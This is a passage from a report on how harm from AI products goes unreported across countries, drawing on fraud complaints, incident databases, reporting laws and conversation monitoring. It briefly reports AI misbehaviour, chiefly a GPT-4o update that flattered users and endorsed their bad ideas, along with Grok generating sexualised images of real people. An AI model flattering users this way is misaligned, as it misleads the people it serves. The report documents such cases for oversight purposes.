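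Similarly, in a staged rollout, a company's local managers, resellers and business partners may be more careless where nobody is likely to expose them. If that carelessness doubled the number of victims in imaginary country B from 40 to 80, the chance of hearing nothing would fall only from 96% to 92%.

#### How far the result travels

A shrinking local economy could both close a newspaper and lead companies to break more rules. To check for this, the researchers used the spread of Craigslist, a classified advertising website that took income from newspapers. Closures linked to Craigslist's arrival also led to more violations. The effect was concentrated in counties with only one local newspaper and in facilities of larger, better-known companies, which newspapers cover most. When the researchers assigned closure dates at random 1,000 times, the average effect was close to zero.

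But 33 closures is a small number, and the affected counties still had national newspapers, federal regulators and courts, so the study can't show what happens where a government censors the whole press. Even an early market with ten newspapers may have none that would print a damaging story about a big advertiser. US newspapers got about 60% of their income from advertising, and Heese and colleagues cite research showing that local papers slant their coverage in favour of local companies that advertise.

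### Attacks that never reached the news

Even a willing reporter needs a way to learn what happened. In *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, Weidmann (2015) measured how mobile phone coverage affects this in Afghanistan by comparing military records of almost all insurgent attacks with international media reports. Attacks in places with phone coverage were more likely to be reported.

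This can badly mislead researchers who count violence from news stories. Suppose 100 attacks take place in districts with phone coverage and 100 in districts without it, and the media report 40 of the first group and 20 of the second. Anyone who counts news stories will conclude that phones double the violence. In Weidmann's data, phone coverage seemed to increase attacks when they were counted from media reports, but the effect disappeared when they were counted from the military records.

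This study measures detection, which the study of newspapers does not. Its estimate depends on the military having recorded nearly every attack, but soldiers may also have missed attacks in remote places. If so, the true effect of phone coverage on reporting is larger than the estimate. The setting is also extreme, and phone coverage may matter less for reporting harm from an AI product. Most people who use one have a connection, although bystanders may not.

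Weidmann also offers a test that doesn't need military records. The media are likely to report an attack that kills 20 people whether or not the area has phones. If phones only affect reporting, their apparent effect on violence should shrink as attacks become more severe. Weidmann applied the test to an earlier study that had linked phones to violence in Africa, found this pattern, and concluded that reporting bias may explain much of the earlier finding.

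A company could compare early markets in the same way. If users in one country report a tenth as many wrong charges as users in another, but just as many emptied bank accounts, they probably suffer wrong charges that they don't report. The test fails if severe harms also go unreported, as they did near Harare. That could happen with software, because many of the serious harms it causes are much less visible than a bomb.

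### Victims who do not complain

The nine US fraud cases with known victims show what share of harmed people complain, unlike the moderator counts and the newspaper study. Raval also used the victims' postcodes to examine who complains.

In one fraud case involving payday loan applications, people in mostly Black areas were 2.85 times as likely as the average American to be victims, but filed only 1.42 times as many complaints per person. An official who looked only at complaints would have greatly underestimated how much more often this fraud affected people in those areas.

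Across all nine cases, the number of complaints per victim was 61% lower in an entirely Black area than in an otherwise similar area with no Black residents. The figure for Hispanic residents was 43%. These estimates account for income, education, age, unemployment and several other differences between areas. If 10 in every 1,000 victims complained in an area with no Black residents, about 4 in every 1,000 would complain in an entirely Black one.

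To try to find out why, Raval then repeated the calculation for different kinds of loss and different places to complain. The table shows how much lower complaints per victim were where each group made up 100% of residents than where it made up 0%.

| Complaints included | Black residents | Hispanic residents |
|---|---|---|
| All nine cases | 61% lower | 43% lower |
| Typical losses of $30 to $110 | 52% lower | 76% lower |
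| Typical losses above $2,000 | 80% lower | 47% lower |
| Complaints to government agencies | 82% lower | 58% lower |
| Complaints to Better Business Bureaus | 51% lower | 71% lower |

The gap in complaints persists even when victims lose thousands of dollars. This suggests the cause isn't simply that victims in these areas don't know they were cheated or where to complain, because they would notice such a large loss and have a strong reason to find out. If they distrusted the government, they should be more willing to complain to the private Better Business Bureaus, but the gap there is larger for Hispanic areas and, though smaller, still large for Black areas. In the one case with plenty of complaints to both the government and the Bureaus, the two gaps for Black areas were similar.

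Raval concludes that the most likely explanation is a broader lack of trust in other people and in mainstream institutions. In US surveys, 39% of white respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with 16% of Black and 17% of Hispanic respondents. However, Raval reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations. The data describe postcodes rather than individuals, so they can't show that the people who didn't complain were the ones who lacked trust.

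#### What the fraud cases leave out

Raval included only cases with at least 150 complaints, which excluded frauds whose victims almost never complained. The authorities might never have heard of such frauds. Some frauds therefore probably have lower reporting fractions than any in the study.

To correct for uneven reporting, Raval gives more weight to complaints from areas where people complain less. A complaint from a typical mostly Black area counts about double. With these weights, fraud appears about 3.5 times as common in entirely Black areas as in areas with no Black residents, compared with only 30% to 40% more common in the raw complaints. A company could weight complaints from its early markets in the same way, but this would not reveal harm in a market that produced no complaints.

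Making the complaint form easier to use helps a little. When the Federal Trade Commission redesigned its website for reporting fraud, complaints rose by 28%, according to INFORMS's *Research Reveals How and Why a Redesigned FTC Website Increased Consumer Reporting* (2025). If complaints rose by 28% in every such channel, Anderson's estimate of the share of fraud victims who complain to the authorities would increase from 4.8% to only about 6.1%.

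The type of harm makes a bigger difference. Anderson reports that 43% of people who paid for an item that never arrived complained to the seller or manufacturer, compared with 6% of victims of fraudulent computer repairs. People whose parcel is missing know what went wrong and expect the seller to fix it, while those who pay for a useless repair may believe it worked. More educated consumers were also more likely to complain.

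### The same law in many countries

All of Raval's victims could complain to the same national agencies. The EU is similar on a larger scale, with one set of platform rules across 27 countries that differ in language, press and habits. If people in one member state filed 50 complaints per million inhabitants under the Digital Services Act and people in another filed 5, the text of the law could not explain the gap.

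Such a comparison would need the same care as comparing drug reports per million people. The first country might have more users, worse moderation in its language, or a consumer group that helps people file. To separate differences in harm from differences in reporting, researchers would have to take a random sample of moderation decisions in each country, judge how many were wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones led to a complaint.

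EU-wide totals suggest that few people use the new remedies. The DSA lets users take disputes with a platform to independent bodies instead of a court. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases in one period and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved. By comparison, TikTok alone removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026. The reversals show that some complaints were justified, but 52% isn't the error rate for all platform decisions, because people are more likely to pursue a dispute when they have a strong case.

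A remedy also covers only certain complaints. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that the centre, one of these independent bodies, took disputes about posts and accounts on six social media platforms. It accepted disputes over removed posts and suspended accounts only if the platform had acted within the previous six months. It would not take a complaint from someone who lost money because of a chatbot's advice.

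A legal right to complain does not guarantee a usable complaint form. The European Commission has made a preliminary finding that Meta's tools for reporting illegal content and challenging its decisions do not comply with the DSA, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Even a regulator with good records may struggle to check whether complaints work. INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* notes that X's report did not meaningfully connect the numbers of hate speech reports received and posts removed.

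#### What a court can find out

A legal case can also reveal facts that no complaint contains. In a US civil case, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. A customer database obtained this way can show everyone who suffered the same loss as the person who complained, including people who never noticed it.

One of Raval's cases concerned Ideal Financial, which bought the details of people who had applied for payday loans and charged them $30 to $40 without providing any service. The authorities had 1,403 usable complaints. The company's records listed about 2 million victims, who lost roughly $60 million to $80 million in total. Counting only the complainants' losses would have given a total of about $50,000.

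Disclosure of this kind comes late, because somebody first has to notice enough harm to start a case. It also may not reach the public. In the largest of the nine cases, with more than 12 million victims, Raval could not reveal the company's name or industry, so a regulator abroad would not learn from the study which company to investigate. Where courts are slow or expensive, or cannot compel a foreign company to hand over its records, disclosure is unlikely.

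A strong legal system in the company's home country can make up for some of this. Haugen's disclosures to an American regulator revealed that Facebook's reporting forms in Afghanistan were mistranslated. No Afghan user could have known how many others had failed to complete a report, or that Facebook's researchers had noticed the problem. But the disclosures came after the Taliban had taken over the country.

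### Why the factors are hard to separate

Raval found that the gap in complaints from Hispanic areas was larger where fewer people speak a language other than English, the opposite of what we would expect if language were a barrier. As the Hispanic share went from 0% to 100%, complaints per victim fell by 45% in areas where 10% of people speak another language, but rose by 20% in areas where half do.

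This is weak evidence that language doesn't matter. The share of residents who are Hispanic and the share who speak another language had a correlation of 0.88, out of a maximum of 1. Few places have many Hispanic residents and hardly any Spanish speakers, so the estimates are imprecise. The agencies also accept complaints in Spanish, while Facebook gave Afghans a half-translated form. Translating the channel may remove most of the effect of language.

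If two factors have a correlation of 0.88, researchers need 1/(1 − 0.88²), or about 4.4, times as much data to measure each one's effect as precisely as if the two were unrelated. If press freedom and working courts were this closely correlated across countries, a study of all 195 or so countries would measure their effects only as precisely as a study of about 44 countries in which the two were unrelated. Adding language, income and trust would make the estimates less precise still.

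The effect of each factor also depends on the others, so no single number measures the effect of language. Suppose that a product harms 1,000 Tamil speakers, and that 50 of them send a report if the form is in English and 200 do if it is in Tamil. If the company has few staff who read Tamil, and they read only a tenth of the reports, translating the form raises the number read from 5 to 20. If the company has enough staff to read every report, translation raises the number from 50 to 200. The increase is 15 reports in the first case and 150 in the second.

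Language can affect how much harm occurs as well as how much is reported. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) reports that Microsoft's chatbot Copilot blocked election questions most consistently in English and blocked only 28% of those in Dutch. If a safeguard works less well in a language that the company's complaint staff can't read, users of that language will suffer more harm and the company will hear about less of it.

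The single-country studies avoid some of these problems, but each measures something different. Heese and colleagues counted penalties, Weidmann counted news reports, and Raval counted complaints per victim. These measures share no common scale, so we can't use them to judge whether losing a newspaper is worse than having an English form. Each study also held the other factors at one level, usually that of the United States, where someone who gives up on one channel can often try another.

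A company could measure the effects of the parts it controls. It could give a random half of its Tamil-speaking users a Tamil form and, separately, send a random half of all their reports to Tamil-speaking staff. Comparing the four combinations would show how much the form adds, how much the staff add, and whether the effect of each depends on the other. No company can randomly assign a free press or working courts, so researchers will have to keep looking for events like the newspaper closures to measure their effects.

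## What public records of AI incidents and launches show

AI has no equivalent of VigiBase, the international database of suspected drug side effects, so a search for where AI products have hurt people has to start with public incident databases, which mostly collect news stories. Companies have also reversed a few launches under public pressure, and in those cases we know who complained and how soon the company acted.

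### How the databases find cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers to submit news articles, legal filings and social media posts. Human editors then decide which ones describe a harm or near harm involving AI. McGregor (2026) recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the database's founder began the work in 2018 because companies kept making the same mistakes.

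When Mengesha and colleagues examined the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2026, it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit stories they happen to read, though some run keyword searches or use machine translation to cover foreign news. A story in Burmese or Amharic will probably enter the database only if someone in this small group searches for it.

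The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor with software instead of volunteers. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model filters out events that seem unrelated to harm from AI, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it could have. Another model records details such as the country. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

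The monitor draws on "reputable international news outlets", which leaves out many local papers and radio stations. OECD's *Event Registry data*, which describes the method used before November 2024, refers to English articles. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and a later article on the same event may become a separate incident. The monitor can therefore list several incidents for a lawsuit that American papers follow for a year, but at most one for a harm that a single Kenyan paper mentions once.

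Incident databases' reliance on news affects which companies and victims appear in them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to investors, warns that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* found no child's own account among its 1,331 incidents involving children, all of which came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms.

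### Few incidents from Africa

African countries accounted for about 1.3% of the incidents in the OECD monitor and 4.2% of those in the AIID between February 2020 and July 2026, according to *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026). Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, about 18% of the world's population.

Lower use of AI probably explains part of this gap. If the average African used AI a third as much as the average person worldwide, Africa would account for about 6% of use. It would also account for about 6% of incidents if AI were equally harmful everywhere. The AIID's share is somewhat below that figure, and the OECD's is less than a quarter of it.

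One of the two shares is also three times the other. Differences in harm or use can't explain this, because both databases cover the same continent over the same period. The AIID scans African news sources and fact-checking services, which may explain much of the gap. A continent's share is a poor measure of harm if it can triple because of how people search for cases.

Africa's true share of harm could even exceed its share of use. Iradukunda cites research that found AI models tend to behave less safely in languages with little digital text, many of which are African. Most of the recorded African cases are deepfakes, scams and other harms involving false information, which are relatively easy to discover. A faulty program that rejects loan applicants in Lagos would be harder to discover because it produces no fake video for a fact-checker to find.

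Some serious harms are discovered only because someone investigates. A July 2026 report described how Boko Haram, an armed group in West and Central Africa, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models to plan attacks and troubleshoot weapons. The group had no reason to complain about the chatbots, and the victims of an attack could not have known that its planners had used one.

Asking people directly also gives a different picture from counting news stories. UNDP's *AI Trust and Safety Re-Imagination Programme* collected submissions on AI harms from practitioners in 60 countries, and the Global South sent the most. This is further evidence that the small number of news-based cases from the Global South doesn't reflect a lack of problems there. The submissions don't measure how common harm is, though, because most of the world's people live in the Global South and organizations may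 have submitted in the hope of getting support from the programme.

The problem extends beyond Africa. Mengesha and colleagues used an estimate that about 18% of ChatGPT's users live in the United States, and many of the rest live in places that English-language newspapers rarely cover. A low incident count from such a country doesn't show that harm there is low. A low count is better evidence when the harm is conspicuous, such as fake videos of politicians, and the country has busy fact-checkers.

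### Collisions that never reached the database

In California, a news-based record of AI incidents can be checked against a compulsory one, which is rarely possible. Companies testing self-driving cars on the state's public roads must report every collision to the state within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AIID's self-driving incidents.

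They treated incidents the way epidemiologists treat cases of a disease. They adjusted the counts for late reports and, where possible, for the amount of use and media attention. They then assigned each month to one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid growth to "rare and mitigated". In the first phase, nobody has recorded a case, but harm may still have occurred.

The AI Incident Database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, where 1 means they rose and fell together and 0 means they were unrelated. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.20. When the researchers assigned phases from each record separately, the phases matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

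In 54% of the months, the AIID had no self-driving incident, although companies reported at least one collision to the state in each of those months. California has many journalists, lawyers and people who film robotaxis. If a news-based record is so often empty there, an empty record from a country where journalists are timid is very weak evidence that no harm occurred.

The AIID probably did not miss serious harm this often, since many of the collisions must have been minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. The two records covered slightly different cars, because the AIID included some incidents outside California and some Teslas under human supervision. The researchers count 85 months between January 2019 and February 2025, but that period has 74, so their exact percentages deserve some caution.

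News coverage could also arrive late. Reports about self-driving incidents appeared an average of 170 days after the incident. A model of the delays implies that half were shorter than about 17 days, so some very late reports must have raised the average. A company that watched the news for three months would catch the typical report but miss the very late ones.

Mileage reports show that the cars drove more between December 2020 and November 2024, while the number of AIID incidents barely changed. Incidents per million miles therefore appeared to fall, but a fall of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.27), so the data don't establish that the cars became safer.

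Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics alone can't determine the phase and recommend panels of experts. They demonstrated this approach by using AIID reports and their own knowledge of the industry to find turning points in California's deployments, such as the crash after which the company Cruise left the market in 2023. The demonstration is weak evidence that a panel would succeed, because the researchers had already analysed the state's collision record. They acknowledge that the AIID reflects patterns of reporting rather than true incident rates, that other analysts might draw the phase boundaries differently, and that measures of exposure are imperfect.

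### Separating more harm from more use

Reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to AIID figures quoted by Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*. The rise could reflect more dangerous AI, wider use or more attention from journalists. Complaint counts in a rollout are ambiguous in the same way. If complaints about an AI tutor triple in two months while its users increase fivefold, complaints per user have fallen by 40%.

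Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate growth in harm from growth in exposure. The analyst first defines who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harmful event to count, and over what period, then estimates total harm and total exposure in two successive periods. The problem is "escalating" if exposure and harm per use are both growing, and "mitigating" if exposure is growing but harm per use is falling. When experts can't narrow an estimate to within a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to classify the problem.

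They applied the method to conversations about suicide and self-harm. They had estimated that bad chatbot responses in these conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which US users sought this kind of support grew faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave a 59% probability to "mitigating", 10% to "escalating" and 32% to the trends being too unclear to classify.

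This result depends heavily on OpenAI's figures. The researchers estimated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by a failure rate derived from OpenAI's published tests. Dividing that estimate by the number of conversations gives back an average of those rates, which were about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. If OpenAI's tests were too lenient, or other companies' chatbots improved less, the real fall was smaller.

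Mengesha and colleagues say that many harms cannot be classified from the available data. Their method also misses problems that rise and fall within a single period, and it works badly for deliberate attacks because attackers don't report their failures. They could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

The method compares reports over time, so it works despite under-reporting only if the rate of under-reporting stays constant. It also doesn't help a company judge its first month in a new market, because there is no earlier period for comparison.

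### Who must report an AI incident

Compulsory reports could fill some of the gaps left by the news. As of December 2026, the main laws specific to AI are these:

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Model providers | AI Office | August 2025 |
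| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | State authorities | January 2027 |

The EU's high-risk rules have the broadest scope, covering uses such as screening job applicants. An amendment postponed their start from August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Systems already on the market when the main rules start will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists incident reporting among the high-risk duties.

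Under EU rules, providers will have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious incidents, according to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. They will report to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred, so harm in an early market outside the EU would normally trigger no report.

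Under the amendment, a company that builds a product on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, will send its reports to the AI Office instead of to separate national authorities. This is a clear improvement, because a single office that receives reports from many countries is more likely to notice when they describe the same fault.

California's law covers only the companies that develop the most advanced models, and only extreme events. These include a catastrophe, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe much more likely. An AI agent that emptied a few hundred bank accounts would probably not qualify. New York has adopted the same definition. In California, a developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

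#### Are most deployments outside these rules?

Mengesha and colleagues wrote that, as of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required or encouraged AI-specific incident reports, leaving "the vast majority of global AI deployments" outside any reporting framework. California's collision reports for self-driving cars are an exception to the first part of this claim, though they cover only one kind of AI, and Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, also appears to require reports of serious incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) notes that Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring companies to report algorithmic discrimination, but the state later postponed the law's start.

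The conclusion about most deployments is still very probably right. The EU has about 450 million of the world's 8 billion people. India has no comprehensive AI law and no clear timetable for one, according to *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025). Even if every country copied the EU's high-risk rules, those rules would not cover most known incidents. An analysis published by MIT used a language model to classify the incidents in the AIID and put 26% in the high-risk category and another 5% in the category of prohibited uses.

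Coverage looks better when measured by use rather than by number of deployments, because a few developers with reporting duties supply the models behind much of the world's chatbot use. But these developers have to report only serious or extreme incidents. Neither the EU nor California requires the authorities to publish the reports, so a regulator in Nairobi might not learn of a fault that a company had reported in Brussels.

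McGregor explains that companies rarely volunteer detailed records of how their products hurt people because those records would help the lawyers of anyone who sues, as well as engineers. Governments find it easier to collect reports of security flaws, which seem less like an admission of guilt. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would create a path to federal incident reporting.

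#### Old incidents and new rules

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tested 480 AIID incidents from 2020 to 2026 against the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American framework. They used software to search the reports of each incident for keywords suggesting that the organization responsible had monitored its system, notified an authority or withdrawn the product. In 77% of incidents, they found no sign of the monitoring that the AI Act requires. Only 24 incidents (5%) came to light through the organization's own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the rest.

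The researchers call the 77% "non-compliant", but the main duties had not yet taken effect, and news articles seldom mention whether a company monitored its system. The 5% also understates how well companies detect faults, because a fault that a company finds and quietly fixes never enters the AIID. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Many of those incidents may have been technical failures, which software can detect more easily than harm to a person.

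Mumtaz and colleagues also found that organizations had at least partly complied with the monitoring rule in 87.5% of the incidents they detected themselves, compared with 5.3% of the others. They acknowledge that 24 incidents is a small sample and that organizations with good monitoring may be better run in general. A more basic flaw is that they counted how an incident was detected as one of their signs of monitoring, so part of the difference comes from the definition. The study is therefore weak evidence about how much better internal monitoring would do, though it is good evidence that outsiders expose most of the AI failures we know about.

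### Three launches that companies reversed

News-based records say little about how quickly a company responds to complaints. Three well-known reversals are more informative on this point:

| Product | Who objected | Time to the main response | Reach of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | ChatGPT users | 3 days | Worldwide |
| Muse Image feature, July 2026 | Privacy advocates, talent agencies, actors' unions and social media users | Within 3 days | Feature withdrawn |
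| Grok's sexualised images, January 2026 | People in the images, campaigners and governments | About 2 weeks | Partly limited to places where the images are illegal |

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI said its automated tests had looked good and the small share of users who tried the new version had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

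Like Facebook's surveys about its second news feed, this trial measured whether people liked the product, and people often like flattery. The problem became obvious when millions of people could compare screenshots.

In July 2026, two months before the Muse agent, Meta released an image generator called Muse Image. One feature let users type in the name of any adult's public Instagram account and create pictures from its photographs. IANS's *Meta discontinues AI image generation feature within three days of launch* (2026) reports that Meta included every such account unless its owner had opted out, and did not notify the owner. After protests, Meta said the feature had "missed the mark" and withdrew it.

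People might never have found out that someone had used their photographs, so Meta could not have relied on them to complain. The critics could object to the design without finding a victim. Actors' unions and talent agencies also employ staff to protect people's images, while a student in a small Indian town has no such staff. India's information technology secretary said the government was prepared to examine the feature if it received a complaint. That is also passive reporting, and it requires the people least likely to know what has happened to complain first.

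#### Grok and local law

The Grok case complicates the idea that weak complaint channels hide harm, because regulators outside the richest countries acted early and forcefully. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block the chatbot, on 10 and 11 January 2026, and X announced its main restrictions on 14 January. British and Californian authorities had also opened investigations by then, so we can't tell how much the two blocks contributed to X's decision.

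Both governments could act quickly partly because Grok posted many of the images publicly on X. Officials in Jakarta could see the problem without receiving complaints from Indonesian women, and foreign newspapers were already covering it. Both governments also had the power to block websites and were used to doing so. Governments can use the same power against their critics, so a country with a constrained press may still be able to stop a product quickly. Neither advantage would have helped with a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice in private conversations.

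X restricted all users from editing photographs of real people, but stopped them from generating new images only where such images were illegal. Indonesia's and Malaysia's blocks may have helped protect people everywhere from edited photographs, but they could not guarantee the same protection from newly generated images.

A company that follows local law by waiting for an explicit ban will leave a known harm in place longest where legislators are slowest, which can include rich countries. The EU's explicit ban on AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, almost eleven months after Indonesia blocked Grok. According to Orrick, the ban covers systems designed to make such images, as well as those where such images are foreseeable and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The EU had other laws it could use in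 the meantime.

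## Finding harm from AI use without waiting for complaints

Officials in Jakarta could see what Grok was doing because it posted its images in public. Most chatbot conversations are private, but the company that runs the chatbot can usually read them, because every question and answer passes through its servers. A drug maker learns nothing about a patient unless somebody reports back, but a chatbot company can search its conversations for dangerous advice even in a country where nobody complains.

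### How a company monitors conversations

The company first decides what to look for, such as a chatbot telling someone with signs of a heart attack to wait until morning. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes detailed guides that set out how users show distress and what good and bad replies look like. Outside mental health experts review these definitions.

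The company then chooses which conversations to check. A random sample is easy to draw, but it contains few conversations in languages with few users. If one conversation in 200 is in Amharic, a sample of 100,000 contains about 500 Amharic conversations. A sample that size would miss a harm that occurs in one Amharic conversation in 1,000 61% of the time. Drawing a separate, larger sample in each of these languages makes such a miss less likely.

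For very rare harms, the company has to scan every conversation. In imaginary country B, the product hurt 40 of its 2 million users, and the company could expect 0.04 complaints. Suppose each harm is visible in one conversation. A program that scans every conversation and recognises 30% of the harmful ones should find 12 of the 40. If it scans only 1% of conversations, the expected number found drops to 0.12, and there is an 89% chance of finding none.

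No staff could read every conversation, so a classifier scans them. People who know the language and the subject then read some of the conversations it flagged, to find false alarms, and some it didn't flag, to find missed cases.

False alarms matter most when the harm is rare. Suppose 1,500 of a million users show signs of planning suicide, and the classifier flags 80% of them but also 0.5% of everyone else. It will flag 1,200 real cases and about 5,000 false ones, so the raw count will be about four times the true number. A company that knows both rates can correct the count by subtracting 0.5% from the 0.62% of users flagged, then dividing by the difference between 80% and 0.5%, which gives the true rate of 0.15%.

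Human reviewers make mistakes too. When clinicians judged chatbot replies for OpenAI, pairs of them agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

Finally, the company divides the number of cases by the number of users in each country and language. Drug regulators often have to guess how many people took a medicine, but a chatbot company already knows how many users it has.

A classifier finds only the kinds of harm it was built to find. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach called Clio, which the AI company Anthropic uses to study conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Clio groups similar conversations and Claude labels each group, with the aim of discovering uses that nobody thought to look for. Clio could still miss a rare harm in a small language, because a few dozen conversations may not form a group of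 their own.

#### Privacy limits

People tell chatbots things they would hide from their families. If officials in a country that jails its critics obtained a list of users whose conversations a company had flagged, those users could be in danger. A company can reduce the risk by using software to do most of the reading, removing names before staff see anything, deleting the sampled conversations afterwards and publishing only totals.

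Each of these precautions somewhat weakens monitoring. If a company flags 0.15% of weekly users and publishes a language's rate only when at least 50 users are flagged, the language needs about 33,000 weekly users before its rate appears. If the classifier works badly in that language and flags only 0.05%, the language needs 100,000. The rule therefore hides the rates for languages in which monitoring is already poorest, though the company can pool several months of data or use the figures internally.

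Users who know that a company monitors their conversations may also avoid sensitive subjects. The recorded rate of harm would then fall even if people were no safer.

### The people who never appear in a public record

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million of its more than 800 million weekly users, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania was 0.07%, or 560,000 people, and the two groups may overlap.

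About 18% of users live in the United States. If they resemble the rest, about 216,000 Americans a week had such conversations about suicide. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 US entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database about harmful chatbot replies on suicide or self-harm, and only six described an individual's case.

OpenAI counted people in distress, many of whom ChatGPT may have helped, while the database entries concern people whom a chatbot may have harmed. But if ChatGPT had made matters seriously worse for one in 1,000 of the 216,000, that would be 216 people in a week. News reports could not show whether the true number was 2 or 2,000. A reviewer with access to the conversations could at least check how the chatbot had replied.

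OpenAI calls its figures an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. Because the events are so rare, a small change in the definition can greatly change the result. A rise from 0.15% to 0.2% could mean that users were in more distress or that the classifier had improved.

Outsiders also depend on what companies choose to publish. As of May 2026, Google had not released a comparable figure for Gemini, the second most widely used chatbot, so Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that its users behaved like ChatGPT's.

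OpenAI published only a worldwide percentage, with no breakdown by country or language. This is the most serious gap for a staged regional rollout, because readers can't tell whether the rate in Hindi is twice the rate in English, or whether the classifier can recognise suicidal planning in Hindi at all.

### When the classifier misses a language

A classifier meant to make up for weak complaint channels fails to do so if it misses harm in the local language. Suppose a company has a million users in each of two markets, A and B. The product harms twice as many people in B as in A, but the classifier handles B's language badly.

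| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Users harmed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share the classifier recognises | 80% | 30% |
| Cases found | 800 | 600 |
| Apparent harm rate | 0.08% | 0.06% |

Market B looks 25% safer than market A, although it is twice as dangerous. This misleading comparison is also more convincing than a lack of complaints, because the company did look for harm, and the 600 cases it found seem to prove that its monitoring works.

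Facebook's missing classifiers in Ethiopia and Copilot's patchy safeguards in Dutch showed that large gaps between languages are realistic. Dai and colleagues describe a study of YouTube in which volunteers installed a browser extension and reported videos they regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations supplied a disproportionate share of these videos, some of which broke its rules, and people who didn't speak English were the worst affected. A safeguard and a classifier trained on the same English examples will probably fail in the same languages.

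Checking a random sample by hand is an unreliable way to measure how well the classifier works in market B, because a sample of 5,000 users would contain only about 10 who had been harmed. Reviewers can find more by concentrating on conversations that the classifier scored just below the threshold for flagging. This takes much less work, but it still misses harm in conversations that received low scores.

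The company can also test the classifier on conversations it knows are harmful, much as it can test a complaint form with planted complaints. It could ask native speakers to write 200 such conversations. If the classifier flags 60 of them, it recognises about 30%, so the 600 cases in market B imply about 2,000 victims. Sampling error in the test alone gives a range of roughly 1,700 to 2,500, all of it well above the 1,000 victims in market A.

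The test is reliable only if its conversations resemble real ones. Writers who translate English examples will leave out local slang, and they may not reproduce the way many people mix two languages in one sentence. The classifier will probably do better on the test conversations than on real ones, in which case the corrected figure for market B is still too low.

Improving a classifier can make a market look more dangerous. If the share of harmful cases it recognises in market B rises from 30% to 60%, the number of detected cases doubles to 1,200 with no increase in harm. A company with a fixed threshold for stopping the rollout might stop it because monitoring improved. Running the old and new classifiers on the same month of conversations would show how much of the rise came from the new classifier.

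### What the conversations leave out

A conversation log ends when the user closes the app. If a chatbot tells someone to double the dose of a medicine, the log records the advice but usually not whether the person followed it. Advice that looks harmless can also hurt someone whose circumstances the chatbot didn't know.

Many victims never use the product. A scammer may have a friendly conversation with a chatbot about how to write a letter from a bank, and the person who loses money never appears in it. Developers also see much less of how their model is used when another company builds it into its own product, and nothing when people download it and run it on their own computers.

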